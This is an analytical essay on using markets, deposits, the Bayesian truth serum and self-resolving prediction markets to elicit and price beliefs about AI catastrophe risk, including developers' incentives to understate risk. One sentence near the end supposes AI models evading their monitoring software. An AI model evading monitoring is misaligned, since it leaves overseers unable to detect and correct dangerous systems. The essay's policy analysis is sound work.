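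Under a similar scheme for AI, a developer might pay a deposit for each unit of assessed risk. If a unit carried $40 million of expected harm, as in the earlier example of a $40 trillion catastrophe, Lemoine's rule of thumb would suggest a deposit of up to $120 million. But an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, whereas climate change does some damage every year. If developers lost their deposits only in a catastrophe, and traders put its chance at 1 in 10,000, a share would sell for about $12,000 less than the deposit, roughly one day's interest on $120 million at 4%. Even if traders came to think the danger was ten times as great, a small change in interest rates could hide the effect on the share's price.

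The regulator could instead base refunds on harm it can measure each year, such as losses from cyberattacks carried out by AI systems. The price of the shares would then change noticeably as traders revised their forecasts of those losses. Developers would have useful knowledge to trade on, but a developer that feared a catastrophe with no smaller incidents beforehand would expect full refunds until the catastrophe happened.

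## What keeps beliefs honest if the catastrophe is never observed?

In a prediction market, traders who misjudge events lose money to traders who judge them better. This depends on resolution, the settling of a contract by an observed outcome. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if a certain kind of event happens. One trader buys these contracts because she thinks such events are 20% likely, but they actually happen 5% of the time, so on average she loses half of what she stakes. If she bets a tenth of her remaining money on each of 50 such events in turn and two of them happen, she ends up with about 2% of what she started with. The people who bet against her now have her money, so their opinions have more influence on later prices.

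### What prices reveal when bets do settle

Even when the outcome is observed and bets are settled, a price need not equal the traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a model in which each trader cares only about expected winnings and stakes a fixed budget. Suppose ten traders have $100 each, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 20 cents. Two traders think the event is more than 20% likely, so they spend $200 on 1,000 contracts. The other eight think it is less likely and bet against it at 80 cents a contract, so their $800 also buys 1,000 contracts. The two sides match at 20 cents, no matter how far above or below 20% each trader's belief is.

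If the two optimists think the event is 25% likely and the other eight think it is 1% likely, the average belief is 5.8%. If the two think it is 95% likely and the eight think it is 15% likely, the average is 31%. In Manski's model, a price *p* is compatible with any average between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At a price of 1 cent, the average could be anywhere from 0.01% to almost 2%, so the uncertainty is proportionally greatest for unlikely events such as catastrophes.

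Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that the gap depends on how people bet. Suppose traders have equal wealth and each bets the amount that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth, which means betting more when the price is further from their belief. The price then equals the average belief, so it would be 5.8 cents in the first case and 31 cents in the second. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell which model describes the traders better.

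Recent evidence on the accuracy of prediction markets is mixed. An analysis in Asterisk (2026), by the head of a forecasting company, covers 6,797 real-money prediction markets on Polymarket and Kalshi. It includes only questions whose answers could inform a decision, which excludes most of the betting on both sites. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, there was no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. Accuracy has not improved since early 2025.

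The markets did well on some prominent questions. In June 2025, when many Middle East experts dismissed the idea of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, traders put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and bombers were already on their way. The markets did worse on less popular subjects. Kalshi's early markets on COVID-19 attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders saw a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain threshold, which they then did.

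A few dozen markets are about AI, most of them on which company will have the best model on a given date, and according to the analysis they are too poor to guide anyone's decisions. It concludes that prediction markets can help people monitor known risks, but finds no evidence that they detect new ones. Its explanation is that a story must already be big before enough traders take an interest. A hazard known only to one AI developer would therefore be the hardest kind for such a market to detect.

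### Bets that nobody can settle

A catastrophe-probability permit is not settled by whether a catastrophe happens. At the end of the year, the developer surrenders enough permits to cover the risk the regulator assessed, whether or not that assessment was right. A developer that judged the danger more accurately than the regulator is not paid for it.

The market may even reward the wrong developers. In an earlier example, A's engineers concluded that their true risk was ten times the assessed figure, so A abated 44.5 units at a permit price of $34.5 million. If no catastrophe happens, A ends the year $50 million poorer than if it had ignored the danger, abated less and bought more permits at that price, even if its engineers were right. After several such years, a less worried rival would have more money to spend on permits.

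Nobody would be left to collect a bet on human extinction. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same problem in an ordinary company. A manager asks an employee how likely the company is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises a reward at the end of the quarter if the answer is accurate. The company can pay only if it survives, so the employee does best by answering zero, whatever the true risk. A prize for accurate forecasts of an AI catastrophe would encourage the same answer.

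The economist Robin Hanson has suggested selling tickets to refuges where people could shelter from a disaster. A ticket is useful during the disaster, so its buyer doesn't need to collect any money afterwards. If someone would value a place in a working refuge at $10 million and sees a 0.1% chance of needing it this year, the ticket is worth $10,000 to them. At a 1% chance, it is worth $100,000. But a price of $10,000 could also mean they see a 1% chance of disaster and think the refuge has a 10% chance of working. If no shelter could withstand an AI catastrophe, the ticket would be worthless no matter how likely people thought the catastrophe was.

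Stuart Armstrong worries in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that people who overestimate the risk in such markets lose a little money every year, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Even then, they lose only if the refuges honour their tickets and people outside fare worse. Armstrong considers collecting the winnings a smaller problem, because people might survive some disasters or have time to trade before the end.

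Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, and a trader who thinks it is 0.1% sells contracts that pay $1 if a catastrophe happens that year, for half a cent each. The trader is badly wrong, but still has a 90% chance of making a profit every year for ten years.

### How little survival teaches

Ten years without a catastrophe would reveal little about whether the annual risk is 0.1% or 1%. The chance of that happening is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, at the lower risk and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, at the higher one. This evidence favours the lower risk by only about 1.09 to 1, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up 52% confident in the lower one.

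It would take about 254 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1. Smaller risks are even harder to tell apart. In the toy market for AI permits, the cap limits the total assessed risk to 1 in 10,000 a year. The world would have to survive for about 2,600 years under the same conditions to favour that figure by 10 to 1 over a risk ten times as high. AI systems change too quickly for even ten years of survival to be evidence about a single kind of system.

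Armstrong proposes betting on near misses. His examples include a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and accidents in the nuclear and biotechnology industries. People survive these events and they happen repeatedly, so traders who are too relaxed would lose money as regularly as those who are too alarmed. Contracts that pay out on observable AI losses would work the same way.

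But someone still has to work out what the near misses imply about the risk of catastrophe. If traders expect five serious AI incidents next year and one in 1,000 turns into a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 0.5%. If one in 100 does, it is about 5%. Betting on incidents could improve the forecast of how many will occur, but no bet would settle what fraction would become catastrophes.

### Prelec's truth serum

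Other methods pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest rewards two people for giving the same answer, which encourages them to say what most people would say. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises the animal in a photograph as an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because a partner is unlikely to know the species.

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a cleverer method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. A respondent who chooses answer *k* scores

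ln(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*q*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of respondents who chose *k*, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term, the information score, is positive when *k* is more common than predicted. The second term sums over all possible answers and penalises the respondent if their own predictions, *q*ⱼ, differ from the actual shares.

Suppose a regulator asks 100 experts whether a planned type of AI model carries a catastrophe risk closer to 40 or 400 in a million. At first, the experts all agree that either 60 of them have seen evidence for the higher figure or only 20 have, and that these two possibilities are equally likely.

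An expert who has seen the evidence thinks the first possibility is 75% likely and predicts that 50% of the experts will answer 400. An expert who hasn't seen it thinks the first possibility is 33% likely and predicts that 33% will answer 400. If 60% of the experts answer 400, the geometric mean of the predictions is about 42.5%, so that answer is more common than predicted and earns an information score of ln(60/42.5), or 0.34. The table gives the other information scores.

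| Case | Score for answering 400 | Score for answering 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 experts answer 400 | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20 experts answer 400 | −0.59 | +0.24 |
| Expected by an expert who has seen the evidence | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Expected by an expert who has not | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Each expert expects to do best by answering honestly. Experts who have seen the evidence infer that many others have too, and they expect colleagues who haven't seen it to underestimate how many have, so they expect 400 to be a surprisingly popular answer. Experts who haven't seen it reason the same way about 40.

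This argument assumes that there are many experts, that they start from the same beliefs, and that they expect each other to be honest. It also assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) calls this the critical assumption and cites many experiments in which people do so.

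The assumption fails for the knowledge that outsiders most want from AI developers. Suppose A alone has found a flaw in its model and knows that nobody else could have noticed it. The other 99 respondents answer 40 and predict that a third of the group will answer 400. If A honestly answers 400, only 1% of respondents have chosen that answer, and A's information score is about −3.5. A would score higher, about +0.4, by hiding the flaw and answering 40 like everyone else.

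### A market settled by its last trader

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can settle without anyone observing the outcome. Traders arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees every earlier prediction, and reports a new probability. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, *α*. The last trader becomes the reference agent, whose report is used in place of the missing outcome.

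If a trader moves the prediction from *q*₀ to *q*₁ and the reference agent reports *r*, the trader receives

*r* ln(*q*₁/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]

For example, a trader who raises the prediction from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 if the last prediction is 25% and loses 0.053 if it is 8%. The idea is that the last trader has seen all the earlier predictions, so theirs is the best available substitute for the truth.

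But a trader can influence the reference agent by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market starts at 50%. The first trader's evidence could justify a belief of either 49% or 99%, and it justifies 49%. The second and last trader has almost no evidence and mostly copies the first. If the first trader falsely reports 99%, the second will report about 99% too. The false report earns the first trader about 0.64 more than an honest one, because the payment is higher when two traders confidently agree than when both are unsure.

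To prevent this, the market scores a trader only if at least *k* others trade afterwards. The last *k* traders, including the reference agent, receive a flat fee, so they gain nothing by lying. The random stop keeps traders from knowing whether they will be among the last *k*. If the organiser wants an average of 40 scored traders and sets *k* at 10, *α* should be 1/50. Each trader then has an 18% chance of receiving only the flat fee.

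With enough later traders, one person's lie hardly affects the final report. In the model, it can shift what the liar expects the reference agent to believe by at most

¼[(1 − *η*)/*η* − *η*/(1 − *η*)] × (1 − *δ*)^*k*

The number *η* is the smallest probability that any trader will see any particular piece of evidence. The term 1 − *δ* measures how similar the evidence looks whether or not the event will happen. It equals 1 if the evidence is useless and falls as the evidence becomes more informative. The effect of a lie therefore shrinks with each additional trader who brings independent evidence.

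Another theorem gives a value of *k* at which honesty always earns a trader the most. If each trader has a 70% chance of seeing a warning sign when AI is dangerous and a 30% chance when it is safe, six later traders are enough. If warning signs are rare, with a 10% chance when AI is dangerous and a 1% chance when it is safe, the theorem gives 466. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not necessarily the smallest. But only a handful of companies could supply private evidence about frontier AI models, and the most important warning signs may well be rare.

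The proof also assumes that traders are perfectly rational, don't mind risk and start from the same beliefs. Their evidence must be independent given the truth, so that two traders make the same mistake only by chance. But AI developers use similar training methods and read the same safety research. If they all trusted the same faulty test, the last trader would probably trust it too, and the market would pay everyone for agreeing with the mistake.

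### Prices with nothing underneath

Traders in such a market might also all ignore their evidence and repeat the opening prediction. Nobody could gain by being the only one to deviate, so this is another equilibrium, in which the price contains no information. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the payments to make this equilibrium unattractive, because a trader who doesn't change the prediction earns nothing. But traders who had to pay for research might prefer to skip it and earn nothing. They leave research costs to future work.

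Using the last trader as everyone's reference agent also prevents traders from profiting by alternating between reports of 0% and 100%. If the market instead scored each trader against someone a fixed, even number of steps later, each could completely reverse the previous report and still agree perfectly with their own reference agent, which in theory earns them an infinite reward.

Lehmann raises a deeper objection to a simpler version, in which people trade a contract that pays its own closing price. Such a contract has no fundamental value, so its price is a bubble. If everyone expects it to close at 30 cents, it is worth 30 cents, whatever the evidence.

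The price of an AI permit has a better anchor, because inspectors' assessments and the penalty determine what the permit is worth at the end of the year. The inspectors play a role like the reference agent's. But a reference agent should know more than any earlier trader, having seen everyone else's reports, while an inspector may know less about a model than its developer does.

### Do people answer honestly?

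In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people said whether they recognised 72 names and terms, a third of which the researchers had invented. Some participants won $25 if their truth-serum score was in the top third, while the others had a one-in-three chance of winning $25 in a lottery. Some in each group also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The truth-serum group claimed fewer invented items than the lottery group, even when they were paid for each claim, and recognised about as many real ones.

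In a later experiment, the researchers said nothing about honesty and just let participants watch their scores change. Participants still claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that people can learn to respond to the scores themselves.

However, participants had little to gain by lying. Claiming to recognise all 24 invented items would have earned them $2.40, less than a tenth of the prize. In most of the experiments, the researchers also told participants that honest answers would score best, without explaining why. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it could work even if nobody calculated any scores. It would probably work less well on a company that could hire economists to study the scoring formula.

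When people understand the rewards, they may exploit them. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple game that rewarded them for matching other players' reports. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones. People who received a fixed payment were more honest. The game made collusion unusually easy, but a few AI developers answering the same survey every year would also have repeated chances to learn to collude.

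Some of the best results come from methods that rely indirectly on real outcomes. In a 2021 study by Karger and colleagues, with 1,284 participants, people whose pay depended on predicting the forecasts of proven experts were almost as accurate as people whose pay depended on what actually happened. But the experts were themselves scored on real outcomes, and there are no such outcomes for AI catastrophe.

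The table gives results that Lehmann reports for several other methods, including three from 2025.

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slamka and colleagues (2012) | Markets settled by their own prices | Slightly less accurate than an ordinary prediction market, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions |
| Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) | Market settled by its closing price | As accurate as an ordinary prediction market at guessing the contents of an urn, but many participants failed a test of whether they understood it |
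| Atanasov and colleagues (2025) | Scoring people against combined forecasts | More accurate forecasts of unlikely events than unrewarded answers, and about as accurate as scoring against outcomes |
| Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) | Betting on other people's answers | More effort than with fixed pay, but less than when people bet on the truth |
| Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025) | A market in other people's yes-or-no answers | No more truthful than without the reward |

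The result on unlikely events is the most encouraging for catastrophic risk. But every study that measured accuracy had to use questions with known answers, and none of the participants stood to gain or lose billions of dollars from their answers. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend these methods for policy or business.

The truth serum can also give strange scores when real experts answer difficult questions. Lehmann points to a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues that used it for long-term energy forecasts. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25% scored well, as did those who predicted more than 50%, but those in between scored negatively. No possible price could make the middle forecast worse than both of the others. A survey about AI would have to divide risks into similar ranges, and its scores could be just as odd.

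### Surveying the developers who pay

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using the truth serum to decide how much AI developers should pay for the danger they create. Like Soares's apocalypse insurance, the scheme would make developers pay in advance for disasters that would leave nobody able to sue them. Trout would estimate the risk by surveying a large panel of experts, including the developers.

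Every developer above a threshold of computing power would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. Each year, the panel would estimate how likely those disasters were for models trained with different amounts of computing power, and the government would use these estimates to set the fees. A developer that skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model.

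Trout contrasts this with American nuclear power, where the government charged each plant a fixed amount per unit of maximum output, so operators could not lower the fee by running their plants more safely. In Trout's scheme, developers could lower their fees by reducing the risks the panel worried about. They could also reveal how dangerous they thought their systems were without disclosing the technical secrets behind that judgement.

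The survey has a great advantage over a permit auction because its questions are only about danger, while bids also reflect profits, safety costs and guesses about future rules. Fear of a catastrophe lowers a developer's bid only to the extent that the developer would bear the losses itself, but the government could make the survey's reward for honesty as large as it liked.

But developers would have a strong reason to understate the risk, because they pay the fees. Suppose the 100 experts in the earlier example include five developers, and the fee for a run is $40 million for each one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in the average answer. If developer A believes the risk is 400 in a million but answers 40, it lowers the average by 3.6 in a million and saves $144 million on a single run.

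Trout suggests greatly increasing the truth-serum rewards. In the example, A expects an honest answer to score 0.30 points more than a false one, so the government would have to pay at least $470 million a point to make honesty worthwhile. It could use this rate only for developers and pay everyone else much less. But if only 20 of the 100 respondents had seen the same evidence, A's total score would be −0.78, and it would owe about $370 million for an honest answer.

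Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. A would then save nothing by answering 40. But answering 400 would still raise each of its four rivals' fees by about $145 million, so a developer that thought the risk was low might exaggerate it. The developers could also collude. If all five believed 400 but agreed to answer 40, each would save about $580 million a run. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers, but the fines would have to outweigh these savings.

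Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, so that everyone could expect the majority to be honest. But this gives the developers' knowledge little weight in the average. If all five developers answered 400 and the other 95 experts answered 40, the average would be 58, and the fee for a run would be $2.3 billion, compared with $1.6 billion if everyone answered 40. If the developers were right and everyone believed them, the fee would be $16 billion.

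An outsider could learn much more from the developers' separate answers than from that average. But publishing them would give developers another reason to understate the risk, because investors and customers would see which companies considered their own products dangerous.

The survey would probably reveal more than a permit auction about dangers that many insiders had noticed. It would do little to uncover a flaw that only one developer knew about, because an honest answer would score very badly. A permit price might reflect such a flaw if the developer expected inspectors to find it.

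A regulator could settle some of the questions by checking a random sample of answers. As Lehmann notes, honesty is still the best strategy when there is only a small chance that someone will check an answer against the truth. The regulator might ask developers how likely each of 50 models was to evade its monitoring software, then thoroughly test five of them. To keep the incentive equally strong, it would have to make the rewards ten times as large. This would work for a hidden flaw that testers could find, but not for the probability that the flaw would lead to catastrophe.

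Another method, called choice-matching, could link beliefs about catastrophe to observable events. A regulator would ask each developer how likely a catastrophe is and how many serious AI incidents will happen next year. It would group developers who gave the same answer about catastrophe and pay each one partly for the accuracy of its group's incident forecasts. A developer who thought catastrophe likely and expected many incidents would want to be grouped with others who expected many, because it would think their forecasts were accurate. It would therefore have a reason to report its belief about catastrophe truthfully.

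This depends on everyone seeing the same link between the two questions. Lehmann describes a test in Warsaw in which researchers paired a question about paying for solar panels with one about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of people thought support for one went with support for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. AI developers might disagree in the same way. Some could expect a year of frequent incidents to make the industry more careful and a catastrophe less likely.
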